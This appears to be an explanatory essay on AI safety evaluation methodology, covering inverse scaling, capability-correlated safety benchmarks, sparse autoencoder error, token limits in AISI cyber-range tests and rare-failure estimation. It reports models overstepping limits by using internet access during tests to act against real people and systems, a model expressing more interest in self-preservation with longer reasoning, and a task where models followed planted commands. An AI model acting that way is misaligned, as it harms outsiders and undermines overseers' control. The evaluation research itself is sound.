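*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Entrants showed the trend on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organizers then tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including private ones that entrants could not have tuned their tasks to. The models' training compute ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Of 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize and none won a higher one, partly because many entries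 did not show that the failure would matter in the real world. Because entrants were looking for such tasks, the number of winners is weak evidence of how common inverse scaling is.

The winning tasks were easy for people. In one, the model had to redefine π as 462 and then give its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3, apparently because they relied more on what they had memorized. In another, the model had to say what a beagle is *not* a type of, choosing between "dog" and "pigeon". Small models guessed, while many larger ones could answer the ordinary question but missed the "not", so they chose "dog".

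One of the steepest declines was on a basic logic task, where small models scored near 100 percent and most large ones scored near zero. The correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a small model that always answered "Yes" would have scored perfectly without using any logic.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. Training the largest took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, between four and five times as many as for any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Accuracy fell and then rose again on six, and rose throughout on the other. The contest's results had covered five orders of magnitude of training compute, and extending that range by less than one more order reversed the trend on more than half of the tasks.

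Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier distractor task, such as answering the beagle question without the "not". Small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distractor, and large ones do the real task. They offer this as speculation and did not test it. McKenzie and colleagues accept that trends reversed but point out that on three of the six tasks the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones, so an upward turn does not guarantee that the fault will disappear.

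Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. One winning task told the model to repeat or capitalize sentences and to ignore any commands planted in them. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ operations, as models learned to copy the pattern, then fell as they became capable enough to follow the planted commands. A tester who had stopped at 10²¹ would have called the weakness temporary. McKenzie and colleagues expected susceptibility to planted commands to keep growing with scale, unless developers trained models to distinguish instructions from other text.

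All these trends depended on the prompt as well as the model. When Wei and colleagues added a single solved example to the prompt, none of the four remaining tasks still showed plain inverse scaling on PaLM. When the example included its reasoning, PaLM models of every size were almost perfect on the logic task. These prompts removed the fault without any change to the models, so neither the original decline nor the later recovery was a fixed property of scale.

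Performance can also fall as inference compute increases. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They asked trivial questions whose answer was always two, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and inserted irrelevant probabilities or computer code. They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They asked for more or less of it, and they collected five answers to each question without requesting a length, then ranked them by how long the reasoning was.

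Claude Opus 4's accuracy on questions with irrelevant mathematics fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 percent on the same questions, with five distractions each, but only when it chose its own reasoning length. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, because a model that has already gone wrong may write more. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on these questions, and it improved with longer reasoning when the distractions were code and the researchers set the length.

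Performance on the contest's tasks declined little with longer reasoning, which suggests that training compute and inference compute expose different weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4's answers to questions about its own attitudes expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. A safety test at one reasoning length can therefore miss behaviour that appears at another.

Training can reverse this kind of trend too. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that, before this training, an audio model performed much worse when it reasoned for longer. After developers rewarded the quality of its reasoning as well as its answers, accuracy rose to 77.1 percent. The model did best with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, so the result may not apply to models that reason for thousands.

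### Correlation with general capability

If some safety problems shrink as models improve and others do not, researchers could concentrate on those that will remain. In *Safetywashing*, named after their term for presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to tell the two kinds apart.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models. They used this sum, which captured about 71 percent of the variation in scores, as each model's capability score. They arranged all the safety scores so that higher meant safer, then computed the Spearman correlation between capability and each safety benchmark. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it is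 100 percent when two rankings agree exactly and −100 percent when one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts, used in research on human oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Few common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Helpful conversation | 78.7% |
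| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts written to defeat safety training | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Little tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Little knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined correlated strongly with capability. The figures come from models of early 2024, such as Llama 3, and could differ for today's models. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to spend less effort on problems that scaling will probably solve and more on those that will persist or get worse. They add that overall risk won't necessarily fall as models improve, because a more capable model may be more truthful but also more useful to someone building a weapon.

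The advice is sensible for allocating research money, but a high correlation does not prove that scale will fully solve the problem. A rank correlation measures only whether better models score higher, not by how much. On both invented curves in the first table, every increase in compute reduces the error, so the correlation between compute and safety is 100 percent with or without the floor. A researcher needs the scores themselves to estimate the floor.

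The direction of a trend can also change. Larger models gave fewer correct answers on TruthfulQA when the benchmark came out, and McKenzie and colleagues cite it as a case of inverse scaling. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models did better, even among models without chat training, where the correlation between capability and TruthfulQA score was 69.7 percent. Researchers who relied on the earlier trend would have classified truthfulness among the problems that scale makes worse.

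The correlation also does not show what caused the improvement. Developers who can afford to train a large model can usually also afford more safety training, and they may have trained on questions like those in the benchmark. If this training caused the improvement, scores would stop rising with scale once developers stopped doing it. Several of the 26 models also come from the same families, so they provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

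The verdict can depend on how researchers score the same property. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence, 70 percent are right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated 95.5 percent with accuracy in language models, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, correlated only 20.1 percent. The Brier score is the average of

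(P − c)² + P(1 − P),

where c is the model's stated confidence and P is how often it is right at that confidence. A model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better. Scale improves the Brier score mainly by making models more accurate, which leaves open whether it makes their confidence more honest.

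A low correlation does not make a problem permanent either. The jailbreak results fit the finding by Howe's group that larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training, which developers can provide even though scaling alone does not.

### The error that sparse autoencoders leave

One long-running dispute about a residual floor concerns sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading the insides of language models. For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It might have 16,000 directions, called latents, and use about 60 of them for any one token. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a recognizable concept, such as a city or a chemical element. The rebuilt list is never exact, so anyone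 using the dictionary to look for signs of deception has to worry about what the missing part contains.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) fitted a curve with a floor to the reconstruction error of autoencoders trained on GPT-4's activations. With k = 60 latents active at once, the error above the floor falls in proportion to n^(−0.19), where n is the total number of latents, so halving it takes about 39 times as many latents. The floor does not depend on n, but doubling k lowers it by about 6 percent. The formula applies only when k is small, because reconstructing an activation vector becomes trivial when nearly as many latents are active as the vector has entries. The floor therefore exists only while researchers require sparsity, which they do because people can make sense of 60 directions more easily than of several thousand.

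In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the remaining error from the original activations by linear regression. They call the part they could predict linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers of two of Google's Gemma 2 models, linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity. Nonlinear error also fell somewhat at some other layers, though there were fewer autoencoders to compare there.

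Engels and colleagues then tried to reduce the nonlinear error. A better method of choosing which latents to activate cut total error by 3 to 5 percent but left nonlinear error almost unchanged. Using the outputs of autoencoders trained on earlier parts of the network worked better, with the outputs from individual parts predicting between 4 and 14 percent of the nonlinear error. They suspect that this error contains few concepts that a larger dictionary would learn. Their forecast that it will persist assumes that the flat trend continues.

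Later work has looked for the cause in the shape of the activations. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, may lie along a curve, but each latent is a straight direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) develops a theory in which extra latents can go toward representing common concepts of this kind, leaving fewer for rare ones.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested the geometric explanation on 844 autoencoders covering all 68 layers of the same two Gemma models. They also built 150 artificial sets of activations so that they could vary the curvature and the number of dimensions separately. More dimensions slowed the improvement from a larger dictionary, and more curvature left a larger error at the largest size they trained. In the Gemma models, they could estimate a floor only at the few layers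 with autoencoders of three or more sizes. At any one sparsity, three sizes are just enough to determine F, A and a, and leave no data to check the fit. The floors at those layers were in the order the theory predicts, which supports it, but the evidence that curvature is the cause comes mainly from the artificial data.

If curvature causes the floor, the floor applies only to dictionaries of straight directions, and a tool that could represent curves might avoid it. With unlimited compute, even a dictionary of straight directions could get below the floor. It could contain a direction very close to each activation the model ever produces, so that a single latent would rebuild each one almost perfectly. But the number of directions required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so this solution, like Shannon's perfect chess player, is impossible to run in practice. It would also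 defeat the purpose, because a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation would explain nothing about the model.

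## Small test budgets: tokens per task and number of samples

Testers can also keep the model fixed and spend more compute on the test itself. Two common assumptions, made mainly to save money, are that the token limit makes no difference and that failures too rare to appear in a limited number of attempts do not matter. With more compute, testers can rely less on both assumptions, but they can never quite drop either.

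### Raising the token limit

Testers of hacking skills used to have good reason to stop early. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, reports that many earlier models quickly got stuck because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Since about November 2025, new models have been able to make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. The token limit is a temporary assumption, but the belief that it made little difference was a lapsing one, because it was roughly true until models improved.

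*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) examined whether the same holds outside hacking. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks covering command-line work (TerminalBench), software repair (SWE-Bench Pro), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), medical conversations (HealthBench) and expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam). Each attempt had a limit of 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the text grew too long for a model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary.

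The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition they learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other they received only an acknowledgement. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's results from two cyber tests that gave feedback on success, with limits of 50 and 100 million tokens.

The table shows the models' average gain in percentage points when the token limit rose from the usual published limit to the new one. The last column divides this gain by the number of tenfold increases in tokens, because some limits rose much more than others.

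| Benchmark | Usual limit → new limit | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback | Average gain | Average gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million → 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
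| HealthBench | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models have little left to gain on the two software benchmarks beyond the usual limits. The gain on TerminalBench was small mostly because the limit rose by only 37 percent. Models gained almost as much there per tenfold increase in the limit as they did on FrontierMath. The starting limit was also generous. TerminalBench allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes, and the comparison starts from the token equivalent of 3.3 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks by 10 million tokens.

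The results also vary widely around the averages. McFadyen and colleagues report a FrontierMath gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points on only 12 problems, so each problem accounts for about 8 points of the score.

All these figures count an attempt as successful if any submitted answer was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which answer that was. This is reasonable for a cyberattack, since the attacker can usually see whether it worked, but more generous for an expert question, where someone would still have to pick the right answer from those submitted.

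A single long attempt is inexpensive. AISI paid about $10 on average, and never more than $60, for each attempt at 50 million tokens. At that rate, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model. But success rates in AISI's cyber tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 percent at 50 million. If that pattern continued, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

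### When a score stops rising

If a score has stopped rising by the time the tokens run out, the tester has some reason to think the limit no longer matters. McFadyen and colleagues measured this by comparing the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

g = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

The gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens is g. A curve counted as having reached a plateau if g was below 1, which means that the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points. Each curve was then classified by whether its plateau began before, within or after the usual range of published limits, or did not appear in the range tested.

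HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual limit for all six models. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving at 10 million tokens. AISI had tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden string of text, and all ten were also still improving at 10 million tokens. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while most of the newer ones kept improving.

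The threshold is very sensitive to small numbers of successes. On FrontierMath, each curve summarizes 60 attempts, so one success in the second half of the token budget adds 1.7 percentage points and puts g at about 5.5. On the capture-the-flag tasks, two late successes in 355 attempts are enough to count as continued growth.

A plateau can also result from the test's stopping rule. To avoid pointless repetition, McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when a small language model judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent. Without feedback, this rule ended every HealthBench attempt and 94 percent of those on FrontierMath. The models therefore rarely used their full token budget on these benchmarks, and raising it would have changed little without also changing the stopping rule. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 34 percent of attempts without feedback ran out of tokens.

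HealthBench scores barely changed with longer attempts. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts, instead of spending them all on one, and counted the best attempt, the share of conversations with a passing score rose from 50 to 78 percent. On FrontierMath, the same change raised the share of solved problems only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A plateau shows that one way of spending tokens has stopped helping, and a tester may have to try others before attributing the plateau to the model.

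### Newer models and larger budgets

A fixed token limit makes comparisons between models unfair because newer models often gain more from additional tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared models' release dates with how steeply their scores rose once they had begun to succeed. Newer models tended to have steeper curves on hacking, mathematics and command-line tasks. On a scale where 1 means that every newer model had a steeper curve, the correlation was 0.94 for the capture-the-flag tasks and 0.60 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench. It was only 0.20 for SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero for HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam.

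Most of the improvement came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks in this part of the analysis. They usually gained less from restarting than older models did, because they made better use of a single long attempt.

AISI's tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, show that a low token limit can understate a model's abilities. In a range called The Last Ones, a model must complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from AISI, reports that an early version of Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. A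 newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and levelled off at a high score within the same limit.

No model that AISI tested could finish the cyber range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no completed attacks, even by models that could complete one with a larger budget. The ranges have no human defenders, so these results concern weakly protected networks.

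AISI estimates that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. The estimate covers AISI's own cyber tasks and software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week-long task needs billions, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

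### A limit kept on purpose

AISI has kept a low token limit for tracking progress, though it knows that such a limit understates what models can do. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported *cyber time horizons* measured with 2.5 million tokens per task. A time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes with a given reliability, which AISI set at 80 percent. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with this token limit.

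The cap lets AISI compare models from different years under the same conditions. AISI also says that without the cap, success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate. The time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80 percent, and the data contain no such point if the model succeeds almost every time on even the longest tasks in the suite.

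Even the cap had nearly stopped serving this purpose by May. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. With 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, and for the sixth once AISI removed the cap. Longer tasks would solve this problem better than a tighter cap, but they are expensive to build, and AISI would have to pay experts to attempt them.

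A fixed token cap makes results comparable across models, but it also makes progress look slower than it is. Before these two models appeared, AISI had estimated that the capped horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI later estimated horizons at 50 million tokens as well. With that larger budget, the horizon at the current frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours, and the trend for models released over the past year became about 60 percent steeper, which shortens each doubling by more than a third. The 14-hour figure needs caution because, unless AISI has added longer tasks since May, it comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the longest task in the suite. Even if that figure is off, the cap clearly understates the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones.

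The 2.5-million-token limit is therefore permanent by choice, which is defensible for ranking models under identical conditions. It is a poor basis for estimating how fast the danger is growing, and a worse one for a safety case, which has to consider what a criminal could do with more tokens. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, which gives readers both a comparable score and a more realistic one. Readers often cannot judge how token limits affected other evaluators' results. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources describing how evaluators had run their seven benchmarks, and 42 did not give a limit.

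### Zero failures in n trials

A tester with plenty of tokens must still decide how many attempts to make. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p each time someone uses it, and she runs n independent trials without seeing a failure. The probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. She can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any p for which this probability is below 5 percent. The bound is the value of p that solves

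(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

With 10,000 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model a billion times, the test result is consistent with anywhere from zero to 300,000 failures. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, the tester would need 3 billion trials without a failure, three times the number of uses.

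The 3/n approximation is too high for very small samples. With five trials, it gives 60 percent, while the exact equation gives 45 percent. A model that fails all five attempts at a hacking task could therefore still have a success rate of up to 45 percent. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail five attempts in a row 59 percent of the time, but an attacker who let it try 22 times would have a 90 percent chance of at least one success.

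The rule also assumes that the trials are independent samples of what the tester wants to measure. A bound from 10,000 answers to one question applies only to that question. Sampling one answer to each of 10,000 questions gives a bound on the average rate for questions of that kind, but can miss a small risk on a particular question.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it uses only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most probable answer, it complied with 1.6 percent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of them. Qwen2.5 7B had the same 1.6 percent rate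 with a single answer, but its rate after 10,000 answers was 63.9 percent.

Rewording a request, even with no intent to trick the model, also changed how likely it was to give a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million. For the worst of 25 such rewordings, it was 19 percent. A tester who tried only the original wording would have needed millions of answers to see a problem that many users could run into by chance.

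### Forecasting from the extreme tail

Testers cannot run billions of trials, so some try to predict failures that do not appear in a small sample. A question that produced no bad answer in testing may still have some chance of producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a question's *elicitation probability* as the probability that a randomly chosen answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most questions have a tiny elicitation probability, but a few have a much larger one, and a model in wide use will receive more of those few. The paper therefore estimates how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of questions.

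They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the upper tail of such scores has a simple form. If S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst question among n, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

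ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting this back gives the forecast probability, pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

This means that each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies ln p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst question. Suppose the worst question in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, so after another tenfold increase it should be about −2.67. The worst question in 10,000 would then produce the behaviour about once in 460 answers, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who had asked a thousand questions once each would probably have seen no failures.

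Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written questions for each. To save compute, they mostly calculated the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the sample sizes they tried. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and the method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

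The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of those forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

A smaller experiment sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful information. Its results were better, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it would do in an open-ended situation.

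The formula has the same weakness as the fitted curves for model size, since it assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data. Ten scores are little evidence for that assumption. The tests covered increases of at most a thousandfold, but going from a thousand test questions to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. The method's main assumption is that test and real questions come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it is false.

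### Getting more from each sample

The forecasts need good estimates of very small probabilities, which are expensive to obtain by asking the same question repeatedly. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. They alter a copy of the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then sample k answers from the altered copy and calculate

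estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give answer x, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts for a thousandth.

Angell and colleagues could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, a number at which ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers. On their benchmarks, their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester could not use it on most commercial models. It also relies on another model to recognize harmful answers, and extra samples do not correct that model's systematic mistakes.

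*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of rare events in stages, using only the model's answers. It studies prompts that make a model write far too much or repeat itself, which wastes computing power. The method keeps the prompts whose answers score worst, generates similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three thresholds and a fifth of the last group reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The method can work with as few as 200 answers, but only for behaviour that comes in degrees. It would help little with a model that behaves perfectly until it suddenly does something disastrous, because there would be no intermediate scores to guide the search towards the failure.

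### What remains at any finite budget

A tester can sometimes remove the token assumption for a particular attacker. If a criminal group can afford at most 50 million tokens per attempt, a tester who allows 100 million doesn't have to assume anything about longer attempts by that group, though she still has to assume that her scaffold is as good as theirs. But the price per token keeps falling, so the same group may be able to afford 500 million next year, and a failed attempt at 100 million does not show what would happen at 500 million. However high the tester sets the limit, she has no direct evidence about longer attempts.

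Having too few samples is harder to fix than having too few tokens per task, because a test can rarely match the billions of uses that a popular model receives. If a test finds no failures in n independent samples, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Doubling the spending on samples roughly halves this bound, but no budget brings it to zero. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, even a very small bound may be too high.

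Neither larger samples nor better sampling methods correct a difference between the test questions and the real ones. Suppose a fraction w of real uses are of a kind that the test left out, and the model fails on those with probability q. Its failure rate in use is then

(1 − w)p + wq,

and more trials of the same test improve only the estimate of p. If one use in a thousand is of the missing kind and the model fails on a tenth of those, it will fail at least 100,000 times in a billion uses, however many trials the tester has run. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates varied substantially with the way they generated prompts, and they warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

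Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which developers take the openings of past conversations, remove identifying details, let the new model write the next reply and check the replies for misbehaviour. They can then compare the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the actual rates after release. The method is hardest to apply when the model uses tools, because developers may have to reconstruct the files and websites the original model used. Past conversations also come from users of an older model. Jones and colleagues point out that users find new applications as models improve and that adversaries adapt their questions to each model, so some of the most important questions may not exist until after release.

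## Simplified test environments and stand-in models

A test that leaves out something important about the real world remains flawed even with a larger budget. To find out whether an omission matters, testers can add the missing feature, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the result changes. Similarly, researchers can replace a stand-in model with one closer to the system they care about and check whether the earlier finding still holds.

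### One feature at a time

Suppose a model reaches a planted file in 80 percent of runs on a simulated hospital network. The tester then hires someone to watch the network, and the rate falls to 20 percent. The first figure depended on leaving out the defender, so she can't apply it to hospitals that have one.

If the rate had stayed at 80 percent, she would have learned less. Defenders might make no difference, but she might also have hired a poor one, or the planted weaknesses might be so easy to exploit that nobody could have reacted in time. Small samples also make the result less certain. With ten runs of each version, success rates of 3 in 10 and 6 in 10 differ by 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 21 points.

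Features that interact can mislead her however many runs she makes. Suppose she can add alarms, a defender or both, and the attacking model succeeds at these rates:

| | No defender | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 80% | 78% |
| Alarms | 80% | 20% |

Alarms achieve nothing when nobody reads them, and a defender without alarms notices little. A tester who added each feature separately to the simple network would conclude that neither matters. The size of the interaction is

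both − alarms only − defender only + neither = 20 − 80 − 78 + 80 = −58 points,

and it would be zero if the two effects simply added up. This is a numerical version of the difficulty that Knuuttila and Morgan call recomposing.

Testing every combination of ten features would take 1,024 versions of the network. A smaller test takes 12: the simple network, ten networks with one added feature each, and one with all ten. If adding all ten features together changes the result by a different amount than the sum of the ten separate changes, some features interact, but this test doesn't identify which ones.

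### Networks without defenders

AISI's hacking tests have become more realistic in stages. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI moved from public capture-the-flag tasks to simulated company networks partly because the tasks were too simple and included little of the monitoring that real defenders use. But in April 2026 AISI acknowledged that its networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. It therefore could not say whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In May AISI said it was adding active defences, but in July its networks still lacked them.

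AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from AISI's hardest network so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route through it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that automatically blocks attacks on individual machines. The models had to recover a scrambled copy of the research administrator's password.

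Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The models that succeeded on Zero Energy did so with its added controls running, so those controls were not enough to stop them. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret because Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones in many ways, and any of its new features could have been the cause.

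A mistake in the router's settings let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI plans to fix this and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, with everything else kept the same.

Zero Energy still had no security team, human or AI, to respond to alerts. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well with the simulation's virtual machines. These omissions help the attacker, but others may hinder it. The simulated company had no employees for a model to deceive, and none of the neglected old systems that real companies accumulate. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security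 team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that the centre thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for what the models can do on this network, since a better scaffold or a larger token budget might improve their results. The same models might do worse on networks with active defenders, so the findings aren't a floor there.

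Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives another reason for caution. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent on simulated network attacks, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 percent on finding and exploiting weaknesses, compared with 85 percent. The two models scored almost the same on evading detection, at 52 and 51 percent. An undefended network tests the skills that improved but not evasion, so it can exaggerate progress against a defended network. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular may use a stricter standard for "hardened" than AISI does, which would explain why their results seem to disagree.

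Some features missing from test environments are dangerous to add. In a test reported in August 2026, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in total, and gave them internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the models used that access to act against real people and systems outside the test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI responded by pausing its riskiest hacking tests, restricting internet access and monitoring tests as they ran. AISI then ran all the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. It could easily restore access but keeps this simplification for safety, so more compute would not remove it.

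Real use can provide evidence that a simulation cannot. The UK government acknowledged in *When AI leaves the lab*, a report on testing frontier models in its own cyber defence, that synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. But defensive work mostly shows how well a model finds weaknesses, and does not show whether it could exploit them unnoticed.

### Automatic scores and human reviewers

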